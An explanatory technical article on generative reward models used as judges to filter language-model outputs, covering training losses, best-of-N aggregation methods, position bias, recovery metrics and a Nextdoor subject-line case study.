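# Generative reward models as data filters: best-of-N selection and offline preference optimisation compared with online reinforcement learning

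## What is a generative reward model, and how can it filter data?

A generative reward model, often called a judge, is a language model that evaluates other models' answers by writing text. It receives a prompt and one or more answers, and it writes a score, a "Yes" or "No", or the letter of the better answer, often after a passage of reasoning. An older design, the scalar reward model, outputs a single number instead of text. Developers use both designs in place of human graders to improve the answers of a language model that already writes fluently. The model that produces the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The several answers it samples for one prompt are called candidates.

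A judge can act as a filter by picking one candidate answer and discarding the rest, with no further training of the policy, or by labelling a fixed set of answers that is later used as training data. In online reinforcement learning, the judge instead scores new answers during training, as the policy changes.

### Why some answers need a learned evaluator

For some tasks, a short program grades the output by running generated code against unit tests or comparing the result of a calculation with the known one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers are appealing because they return a clear pass or fail and avoid the expense and noise of human ratings. However, they need a problem with an accessible correct answer.

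*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-bench, a set of 80 questions for comparing chatbots. Most of the questions, such as a request for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, had no reference answer. This made a rule-based grader extremely hard to devise, and older automatic measures of similarity to a reference text were no use either.

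The same limit applies in training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its developers trained a judge because automatic checks could not reward open-ended helpfulness. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares copies of the open model Qwen3-8B-Base trained by reinforcement learning, some with rewards from automatic verifiers and others with rewards from a learned reward model. All the copies improved by similar amounts on benchmarks with checkable answers, but the verifier-trained copies stayed far behind on open-ended benchmarks. A language model graded the open-ended answers, so the gap might have reflected preferences it shared with the reward model. A second grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores throughout, but the copies trained with the reward model kept their advantage. This makes shared preferences a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them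 out, because the second grader is also a language model.

Filtering data this way assumes that judging an answer is easier than writing a good one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, call this difference the generation-verification gap and build a training method on it. The gap does not always appear. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 judgments it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. In one case they describe, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. A prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning cut the failures to 6, and a reference solution cut them to 3. Ten questions put to a 2023 model are weak evidence about current judges, but they show that a model can misjudge answers to a problem it can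 solve.

Reference answers therefore help a judge wherever they exist, even when they are too free-form for a program to match. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) applies generative verifiers with references to a range of domains beyond the mathematics, code and logic puzzles where simple matching rules work.

### The scalar reward model

A scalar reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its developers replace the part that makes this prediction with a linear layer, which converts the model's final internal representation into one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The training data usually consist of human choices between two answers. To get from choices to numbers, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that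 one answer beats another equal to $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scalar}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, $y_l$ the answer that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset.

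Suppose the winner scores 2 and the loser 1. The model then gives the right outcome a probability of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give a loss of 0.31, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. A scalar score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

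### From AI feedback to a trained judge

The first language models used as judges had no special training in judging. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained a relatively harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Instead, a language model chose between answers using a short list of written principles. Replacing human labels with a model's choices in this way became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Zheng and colleagues gave grading by prompt its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and found that GPT-4's preferences matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other.

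Two teams then trained the judge itself, and both called the result GenRM. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) worked mainly on mathematics problems. The judge's prompt contains a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Training raises the probability of the token "Yes" after correct solutions and of "No" after incorrect ones, and a new solution's score is the probability of "Yes". A second version generates its reasoning before answering. Because the reasoning can differ between runs, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each solution and averaged the resulting probabilities of "Yes".

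In one example, a man subscribes to two streaming services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The proposed solution mistakes $10 for the combined price and so prices the bundle at $8. A scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The judge recalculated the price as $16 and gave the solution 0.0015.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, turned from correctness to preference. Their judge reads the prompt together with two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and learns to write the token $I$ that names the winner:

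$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the judge assigns to a piece of text. The loss is calculated as in the scalar case, so a judge that assigns 0.73 to the right token has a loss of 0.31. A scalar model scores each answer separately and gets this probability from the difference between the two scores, so its scores always put the answers in a single order. The judge reads both answers together, and its loss doesn't prevent it from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

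For a judge that reasons before its verdict, the loss gains a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2, z) + \log \pi(z \mid x, y_1, y_2)\big],$$

where $z$ is the written reasoning. The first term trains the verdict that follows from the reasoning and the second trains the reasoning itself. Preference datasets record who won and seldom why, so someone has to find a supply of $z$. The obvious method is to let a model write many passages and keep those that end in the right verdict. Zhang and colleagues found the results often poor, since a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. They improved the passages by showing the model that wrote them a correct reference solution, which they withheld from the judge in training. Mahan and colleagues had no references. When they trained their judge to imitate its own successful reasoning,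 its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 67.4%, practically what the untrained model had managed. They did better, at 73.9%, with a loss that sets successful reasoning against reasoning that had ended in the wrong verdict.

### What the writing adds

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the judge that answered "Yes" or "No" at once did about as well as a scalar verifier or slightly better. The gains were larger when the judge wrote out its reasoning. When each system had to pick from 32 solutions to college-level mathematics problems, the scalar verifier chose a correct one 53.0% of the time and the reasoning judge 56.1%, although both had trained only on grade-school problems.

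Mahan and colleagues found much the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their base model. On comparisons like those in the training data, the Bradley-Terry model, the verdict-only judge and the best reasoning judge all reached 73 to 74%. Their results differed more on unfamiliar material. After training on a dataset of mathematics, code and logic, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance on the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, while the trained reasoning judge scored 87.2%. The verdict-only judge scored 70.8%, below the 76.6% of a judge that was prompted but not trained, so training without reasoning had made the judge worse on new material.

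*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs using the same small Llama model and the same preference data. The judge scored clearly higher than the scalar model on two benchmarks of pairwise choice. But a scalar model came first in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 100 evaluators of both kinds. In five of its six groups of questions, the evaluator had to pick the one correct answer out of four; the sixth group has questions with several correct answers and its own scoring rule. The winner, Skywork-Reward-V2, has 8 billion parameters and averaged 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5, though it led by 89.8 to 77.6 on mathematics. Both models date from 2025 and the ranking has surely changed since. Still, a small scalar model with the right training could beat a strong general-purpose judge without the time and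 expense of written reasoning.

### The judge as a filter

Filtering means deciding which existing answers to keep or how to label each one. It never rewrites an answer, so if every candidate is poor, the best one will be too, however good the judge is.

Best-of-N selection is the simplest use. The policy samples N candidates, and the user receives the one the judge picks. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), the judge marks one answer to each prompt as chosen and another as rejected, and the policy then trains on those pairs. Online methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards each answer relative to others for the same prompt, need new judgements throughout training. The table compares the three uses. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training.

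| Use | What the judge sees | When the judge runs | Do the policy's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | N candidates from a fixed policy | After sampling, for each prompt that needs an answer | No |
| Offline preference data for DPO | Candidates collected in advance for a fixed set of prompts | Before training | Yes, once the judge has finished |
| Online reinforcement learning | New answers from the policy as it changes | Throughout training | Yes, between one round of verdicts and the next |

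A verdict affects which answers the judge sees next only in the third row, where each verdict makes the policy more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

### Scores against comparisons

Suppose a policy produces four candidate answers, A, B, C and D, to one open-ended prompt. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 10, giving them 8, 8, 7 and 4. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers at a time and picks the better one. It prefers B to A, both of them to C, and C to D. The two sets of verdicts are compatible, but only the comparisons distinguish A from B.

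The numbers are made up, but real judges produce very similar ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores on a 1–10 scale cluster near the top. Even answers that had lost a comparison averaged between 7 and 8 with some judges, and an answer's score changed from one sampling run to the next. A finer scale does not necessarily help. In Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied.

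Landesberg took 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored as ties although the reference evaluator, the study's trusted measure, favoured one answer. When asked directly which answer was better, GPT-5 picked one 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy on these pairs was 78.5%. The judge could therefore often tell the answers apart, but its coarse scores had hidden the difference. In the example, the preference for B over A is probably informative, but it has a fair chance of being wrong.

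Scoring each answer several times is another way to separate A from B, because a judge can reason differently on each reading, while a scalar model always gives the same answer the same score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds up the scores from several readings. With eight readings on a 1–10 scale, totals range from 8 to 80, which makes exact ties less likely.

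Pairwise judging has its own weaknesses. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, and the order in which answers are presented can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, it gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to run both orders and count a win only if the same answer won twice. Consistency is hard to achieve when answers are nearly equal, as A and B are. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews earlier work in which comparisons agreed better with human opinion but were more influenced by superficial traits such as length and tone, while pointwise scores were more vulnerable to answers designed to fool the judge.

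Scores and comparisons can also contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents judges that prefer the answer they scored lower, and judges whose preferences are circular, so that no ranking fits them all. The verdicts on A, B, C and D are not circular and allow only the order B, A, C, D.

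## How does a judge choose one answer from N?

Best-of-N selection needs a procedure for getting from verdicts like these to a single answer. It has five steps:

1. Sample. The policy writes N candidates for one prompt. Its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, must be above zero, or it would write the same answer N times.
2. Judge. The judge reads the candidates, singly or in pairs, and writes its verdicts.
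3. Aggregate. A short program converts the verdicts into a ranking, or at least into a winner.
4. Break ties. If several candidates share first place, the program picks one at random or puts a further question to the judge.
5. Return. The user receives the winner, and the program discards the rest.

When the judge gives each candidate a score $r(x,y_i)$, the program returns the candidate with the highest one:

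$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i}\, r(x,y_i).$$

In the running example, the scores are 8, 8, 7 and 4, so A and B tie. Breaking the tie at random selects B half the time. Asking the judge to compare A and B directly selects B, but requires a fifth call.

Best-of-N returns a winner even when every candidate is poor. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, counted the cases in which best-of-N accepted an answer below a minimum standard, and the number more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. On a hard prompt, every extra candidate is another chance to overrate a bad answer. Their remedy was to let human labellers reject all the answers on offer, and to train a reward model on those choices:

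$$\Pr(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of rejecting every answer, so an answer with a score above zero is more likely to be chosen than rejected. The program samples a small batch, stops if an answer passes the threshold, and otherwise tries another batch. If no batch contains a passing answer, it can hand the question to a person. In a test based on the sentiment of film reviews, a cautious setting cut failures by 70%, and a setting tuned for speed made generation 22% faster. The reward model in this experiment didn't write verdicts, but the same method could apply a threshold to a pointwise judge's scores.

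### Getting a score from a judge

The simplest score is the number the judge writes. This number doesn't show how close the judge came to writing a different one, which is one reason answers tie.

With a Yes-or-No judge, the program can read the probability of the "Yes" token instead of the word itself, as Zhang and colleagues did. Two solutions that both get a "Yes" may have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70, and the program then knows which to return. The same idea extends to a 10-point scale. The expected score weights each possible score by the probability that the judge assigns to it:

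$$\bar{s}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k \mid x,y).$$

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the scores 7, 8 and 9 for answer A, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for answer B. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the expected scores are 8.0 for A and 8.3 for B, so B ranks higher. Computing the expected score takes no extra calls to the judge, but it requires the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

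If the judge reasons first, one slip can push nearly all the probability onto the wrong verdict. Averaging over K readings reduces that risk:

$$r_K(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the reasoning in reading $i$. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, two readings were enough to beat a single reading in which the judge always wrote its likeliest next token, and accuracy kept rising with more. With their usual 32 readings for each of 32 candidate solutions, the judge writes 1,024 passages of reasoning for one mathematics problem.

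The DeepSeek judge in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* adds up scores from several readings. Online reinforcement learning trained it to write principles suited to the prompt and then criticise the answers, so repeated readings can apply different standards as well as different reasoning. A second reward model, called the meta RM, guides the vote among the readings. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) lists this judge's accuracy at picking the better of two answers, averaged over three sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, as 63.6% with 32 readings and 65.0% when the meta RM guided the vote. Choosing among many answers is harder than choosing between two, as the judge did here.

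Reading every answer many times is wasteful when most verdicts are obvious. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model first produce several quick outputs. If at least 80% of them agree, the system accepts the common result; otherwise it writes out long reasoning. About 58% of the benchmark samples needed no long reasoning. Xue, Wang and colleagues also criticise plain voting for treating every chain of reasoning as equally good, so they train a small scoring model to rate the chains. A judge that makes the same mistake every time will still pass the agreement test.

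### Getting a winner from comparisons

A pairwise judge gives no scores, so the program has to rank the candidates by wins and losses. The most thorough method compares every candidate with every other. In the example, B wins three comparisons, A wins two, C wins one and D wins none, so the program returns B without a tie-break.

*Joint Consistency* (2026) describes several ways to turn such results into a ranking. Copeland's method counts wins and losses, as above. The Elo system, used in chess, updates each candidate's rating after every comparison. The Bradley-Terry model instead fits one score per candidate using all the results together.

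A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons. The program pairs the candidates at random, keeps the winners, and repeats until one is left. If A meets D and B meets C in the first round, A and B win, and B then beats A in the final. Every comparison eliminates one candidate, so N candidates take N−1 comparisons.

The program can also compare each candidate with the same fixed answer, called an anchor, and rank the candidates by the probability that the judge prefers them to it. Win-or-lose verdicts aren't enough, because with C as the anchor, A and B both win and are tied again. An anchor of known quality sets a minimum standard, which comparisons otherwise lack, because the program can return the anchor when no candidate beats it.

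| Method | Judge calls for N candidates | N = 4 | N = 32 | N = 32, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one reading | N | 4 | 32 | – |
| Pointwise, eight readings | 8N | 32 | 256 | – |
| All pairs | N(N−1)/2 | 6 | 496 | 992 |
| Knockout | N−1 | 3 | 31 | 62 |
| Fixed anchor | N | 4 | 32 | 64 |

The last column applies when the program submits each pair twice, once in each order. Call counts are only a rough guide to compute and running time. The judge must process two answers in each pairwise call, and a knockout must finish one round before starting the next. With 32 candidates, a knockout takes five rounds in sequence, whereas the other methods can make all their calls at once.

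### What a knockout can lose

Making fewer comparisons leaves a knockout more vulnerable to a single error. Suppose the judge makes one mistake and prefers D to B. If the program compares all pairs, B drops to two wins and ties with A, but B still wins the tie-break because the judge prefers it to A. In a knockout, one of the three possible first-round draws pairs B with D, and B is eliminated.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) acknowledges this danger but reports that it rarely mattered in the experiments. In each match, several verifiers compare the two solutions on different aspects and the majority decides the winner, so one verifier's mistake need not eliminate a good solution.

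The tournament format also affects which answer wins. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016), a mathematical study, conjectures that a balanced bracket gives the strongest player the best chance of winning and that playing one match per round gives the worst. If the best of 32 candidates wins any comparison with probability 0.8, it survives the five rounds of a balanced bracket with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. If each round is instead one match between two randomly drawn remaining candidates, the probability falls to about 0.28. With real candidates, the chance of winning a comparison varies more by opponent, since a judge should find it easier to reject a terrible answer than a slightly worse one.

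Both figures are low for a judge that is right 80% of the time, and repeating each comparison is the obvious way to raise them. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) presents a knockout algorithm that repeats comparisons and needs on the order of

$$\frac{N}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

of them. Here $\epsilon$ is how far the winner may fall short of the best candidate, measured in the probability of winning a comparison, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of doing worse than that. The number grows only in proportion to N, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

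This guarantee relies on assumptions that may not hold for a language model. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of learning from comparisons, lists strong stochastic transitivity among them, which means that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The errors in repeated comparisons must also be independent. A judge that favours long answers will favour the same long answer every time, so repeating the comparison corrects occasional errors but not this bias.

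A knockout also gives little information about the losers, which matters if the program needs a full ranking. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) has the judge score both answers in every match, then averages each answer's scores over the tournament. With four answers, the finalists get two scores each and the other two get only one, so the lower rankings are based on less evidence.

### Position bias and preference cycles

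Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the first or the second answer in its prompt regardless of content. A simple model adds a bonus $b$ for the first position:

$$\Pr(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(q_1 - q_2 + b),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the qualities of the two answers as the judge sees them. Suppose B is better than A by 0.2 and the bonus is 1. When B comes first, it wins with probability 0.77. When A comes first, B's probability drops to 0.31, so the judge will probably pick A. The average over the two orders is 0.54, which correctly favours B, though only just.

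Asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. If a win counts only when both orders agree, A and B will often tie, because the judge tends to pick whichever answer comes first. When every pair is compared, a tie can count as half a win for each answer. In a knockout, one answer has to advance, so the program must break the tie using the probabilities averaged over both orders, more samples or a coin toss.

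Randomising the order takes less compute. It stops any candidate from having a systematic advantage, but it doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable. *Reward Reasoning Model* instructs its judge to ignore the order of the answers, and measures accuracy on pairs in a single random order. Its accuracy figures therefore include the effect of any remaining position bias.

Swapping the order doesn't eliminate preference cycles. Suppose the judge prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, and all three to D. A, B and C then have two wins each, so an all-pairs count shows a three-way tie, and fitting Bradley-Terry scores would also rank them equally. A knockout always produces a winner, but in this case it is whichever candidate met D in the first round. If C meets D, for example, B beats A in the other match and then loses the final to C. The results wouldn't reveal the cycle, because this knockout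 never compares A with C. Pointwise scores can tie but can't form a cycle, so they are a reasonable way to settle one.

### Results on questions with known answers

Researchers usually test selection on questions with known answers, so they can check whether the judge picked a correct one. In the 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions and a trained judge based on the small open model Gemma2-9B chose among them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, selection raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On 500 competition problems from the harder MATH dataset, choosing from 32 solutions raised it from 28% to 44.6%. Gemini 1.0 Pro did worse as a prompted judge than the trained Gemma model, even when both read each solution the same number of times.

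The judge also needed only five MATH solutions to match a scalar verifier's result with 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. This comparison leaves out the cost of judging. Reading each of the five solutions 32 times means generating 160 passages of reasoning, while the scalar verifier makes 32 short passes and generates no text. Whether the judge saves money therefore depends on how expensive the solutions are to generate.

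On problems like these, the most frequent final answer among the samples is often right, so a program can choose by majority vote without a judge. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting each solution's vote by the judge's score worked better than a plain majority vote. Voting works only when different solutions can share a final answer, which rules out most open-ended writing.

Later judges had more training in reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* trained pairwise judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for picking the right answer and −1 for picking the wrong one. Its main selection test gave every system the same 32 candidate answers to each question. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, from MATH, and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The new judges chose by knockout tournament. The table shows the percentage of questions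 for which each system selected a correct answer.

| System | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B) | 67.0 | 56.3 | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.8 | 56.9 | 46.3 | 56.0 |
| Trained judge, 7 billion parameters | 69.1 | 82.0 | 49.2 | 66.8 |
| Trained judge, 32 billion parameters | 81.3 | 89.8 | 61.1 | 77.4 |
| The same 32-billion judge, five votes per match | 83.0 | 91.8 | 64.3 | 79.7 |

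The lead over the scalar model is large, but the two systems had different base models and training data, so written reasoning may not explain all of it. A fairer comparison is with a judge that had the same base model and data but gave its verdict without reasoning. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters scored 98.3% and the direct judge scored 90.9%. On the harder chat questions, the direct judge led by 85.1% to 81.1%. Reasoning clearly helped on questions whose answers could be worked out, but these results don't suggest that it helps with conversation.

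A second experiment compared ways of aggregating the verdicts, with eight candidate solutions to each MATH problem. The larger judge reached 90.0% with a seven-match knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings, which can use all 28 possible pairs. Taking eight votes on every match raised the knockout to 90.4% but required 56 calls. On this evidence, a plain knockout scores nearly as well as the alternatives with far fewer calls, and if more calls are available, comparing more pairs works about as well as repeating the same comparisons. However, most sets of eight probably contained several correct solutions, so eliminating one early would seldom have mattered.

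In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that generative reward models typically beat scalar models built on the same base model at best-of-N selection on some reasoning tasks, but are slower to respond. They also caution that a judge's accuracy in comparing pairs of answers may not predict how well it selects one answer from N.

### Subject lines at Nextdoor

*Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early commercial use of selection for a task with no correct answer, choosing subject lines for emails from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Each email promoted one user's post and had always used the post's first few words as its subject line. ChatGPT wrote more informative lines, but users clicked on them less. In one case, the click rate for "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" was 56% of the rate for the post's opening words.

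The team then trained a reward model to choose between the two subject lines for each post. They fine-tuned ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, and scored each line by the model's log-probability of outputting "yes" given the post and the line. This made it a generative reward model, although it produced no written reasoning. The training data came from about 50,000 comparisons in live tests, where different groups of users received different lines and the line with clearly more clicks won.

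The trained pointwise model predicted the winner 66.85% of the time. A pairwise version was more complex and reached 64.98% at best. Without any training on clicks, gpt-3.5-turbo was right 42.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The pointwise model chose ChatGPT's lines less often than users did. When it chose one, users agreed 67% of the time, but it picked only 37% of the ChatGPT lines that users preferred.

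That was enough for the filter to turn a loss in user sessions into a gain. Without the filter, ChatGPT's subject lines reduced sessions by 6.5% compared with the old ones, or by 2.8% when the prompt told ChatGPT to extract a line from the post. When the reward model chose between the extracted line and the old one, sessions rose by 1%. Nextdoor could fall back on the old line whenever the model rated ChatGPT's lower. Judging also took little compute per email, because Nextdoor chose a subject line once per post and sent each post about 600 times on average. The team checked the model against new clicks every day and retrained it if accuracy fell by more than 10%.

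Zeng and colleagues measured no further gain from adding more candidates. When ChatGPT wrote five subject lines for a post, the best had a reward score 1.42 times that of a single line. But in a live test with up to five lines, engagement was no better than with the original choice between two. The team suspected noise had hidden an effect, since this test didn't share cached subject lines between groups. Another possibility is that the extra lines raised the reward score more than they raised users' interest.

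## How much of the possible gain does judge selection capture?

As the Nextdoor test suggests, you can't tell from a judge's own scores how much its choices improve the answers users receive. Measuring that requires a trusted reference evaluator and two baselines: picking a candidate at random and always picking the best one.

### Recovery and top-1 accuracy

Recovery is the share of the gain from perfect selection over random selection that the judge's choices achieve:

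$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\bar{O}_J-\bar{O}_R}{\bar{O}_B-\bar{O}_R}.$$

Here $O$ is an answer's quality according to the reference evaluator, and the bar marks an average over all prompts. The subscripts J, R and B stand for the judge's choice, a random choice and the best candidate. Recovery is 100% if the judge always picks the best candidate, 0% if it does only as well as a random choice, and negative if it does worse. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the candidate that the reference evaluator rates highest.

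The two measures can differ widely. Suppose four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.50 and 0.50. A random choice averages about 0.70, so a judge that picks the second-best answer recovers 95% of the possible gain with a top-1 accuracy of zero. In Landesberg's example, by contrast, the qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74, so picking the second-best answer is worse than choosing at random.

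### The idealised case

A simple model shows what recovery to expect from a given judge. For one prompt, measure both the quality $O$ and the judge's score $S$ in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose that the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and that the candidates are independent. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then $rs$. Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, so its expected quality is

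$$\bar{O}_J = r\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i S_i\big] = r\,m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Perfect selection would achieve $m_N$, and random selection achieves 0. Recovery is therefore $r m_N / m_N = r$, whatever the number of candidates.

The gain itself grows with N, but with diminishing returns. The table shows the expected maximum, the gain for a judge with $r = 0.27$, and a measure of how far selection moves the policy's answers.

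| N | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Gain with r = 0.27 | KL bound, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.48 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.63 | 3.17 |

Going from one candidate to four adds 1.03 standard deviations to the best available answer. Going from four to 16 adds 0.74, and from 16 to 64 adds 0.58. A better judge can add more than a larger sample. With $r = 0.5$, four candidates give a gain of 0.51, more than 16 give with the weaker judge.

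The last column is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Selection leaves the policy's weights alone, but it changes how likely each answer is to reach the user. To calculate the change, let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible answers that score below a given answer. A single sample is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The winner of N samples has density $N u^{N-1}$, because the other N−1 samples must all score lower. The divergence is then

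$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Ties make the true divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. The formula doesn't contain $r$, so without ties, a judge with $r = 0.1$ moves the distribution as far as a perfect judge does but produces only a tenth of the gain.

In this model, adding candidates never makes the result worse. This assumes that $r$ stays the same for the highest-scoring answers, and over-optimisation at large N occurs when it doesn't.

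### Agreement across prompts and choice within one

Selection depends on the correlation measured among answers to the same prompt. Researchers testing judges often report the correlation across all prompts and answers together, which can be much higher. Landesberg measured both, with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers: two from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

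GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). Top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

To explain the difference, Landesberg splits each score into the average for the prompt and the candidate's deviation from it:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}.$$

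The per-prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. On some prompts every candidate does badly, so both GPT-5's scores and the reference labels are low, which raises the overall correlation. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so the prompt average $\mu_x$ cancels out. Two judges with the same overall correlation could therefore have very different recovery.

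The normal model predicts a recovery of 27%, six points more than GPT-5 achieved. Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties, which occurred in 67% of pairs. On about 99% of prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score, so the winner had to be chosen at random. But rounding may not explain the whole gap, because reducing continuous scores to 20 levels in Landesberg's own simulation lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

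Rescaling a judge's scores doesn't improve selection. A strictly increasing function changes the scores but keeps their order, so the same candidate still has the highest score. When Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five judges this way, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 points.

The table shows the original results for those five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

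| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within about six points of the within-prompt correlation in every row, so the normal model predicts recovery fairly well here despite the ties. It is less reliable on other material. On 300 questions from RewardBench 2, a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 had a recovery of 86.7%. On 300 pairs from HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, the correlation was similar, at 0.62, but recovery was only 49.5%. Landesberg also tested mathematics problems with objectively correct answers, where the correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%.

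Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. In the accompanying table, that correlation corresponds to a recovery of about 50%, and a correlation of 0.17 to a recovery of 25%. In the main result, however, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%. This doesn't fit the table, so the threshold is at best a rough guide.

### The choice of candidates and labels

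Recovery also depends on how different the candidates are. Landesberg's dataset includes a fifth answer to each prompt, from a model told to be unhelpful. Adding these answers raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. The increase came from easy comparisons that a real best-of-N system would rarely face, and the judge was no better at separating similar answers.

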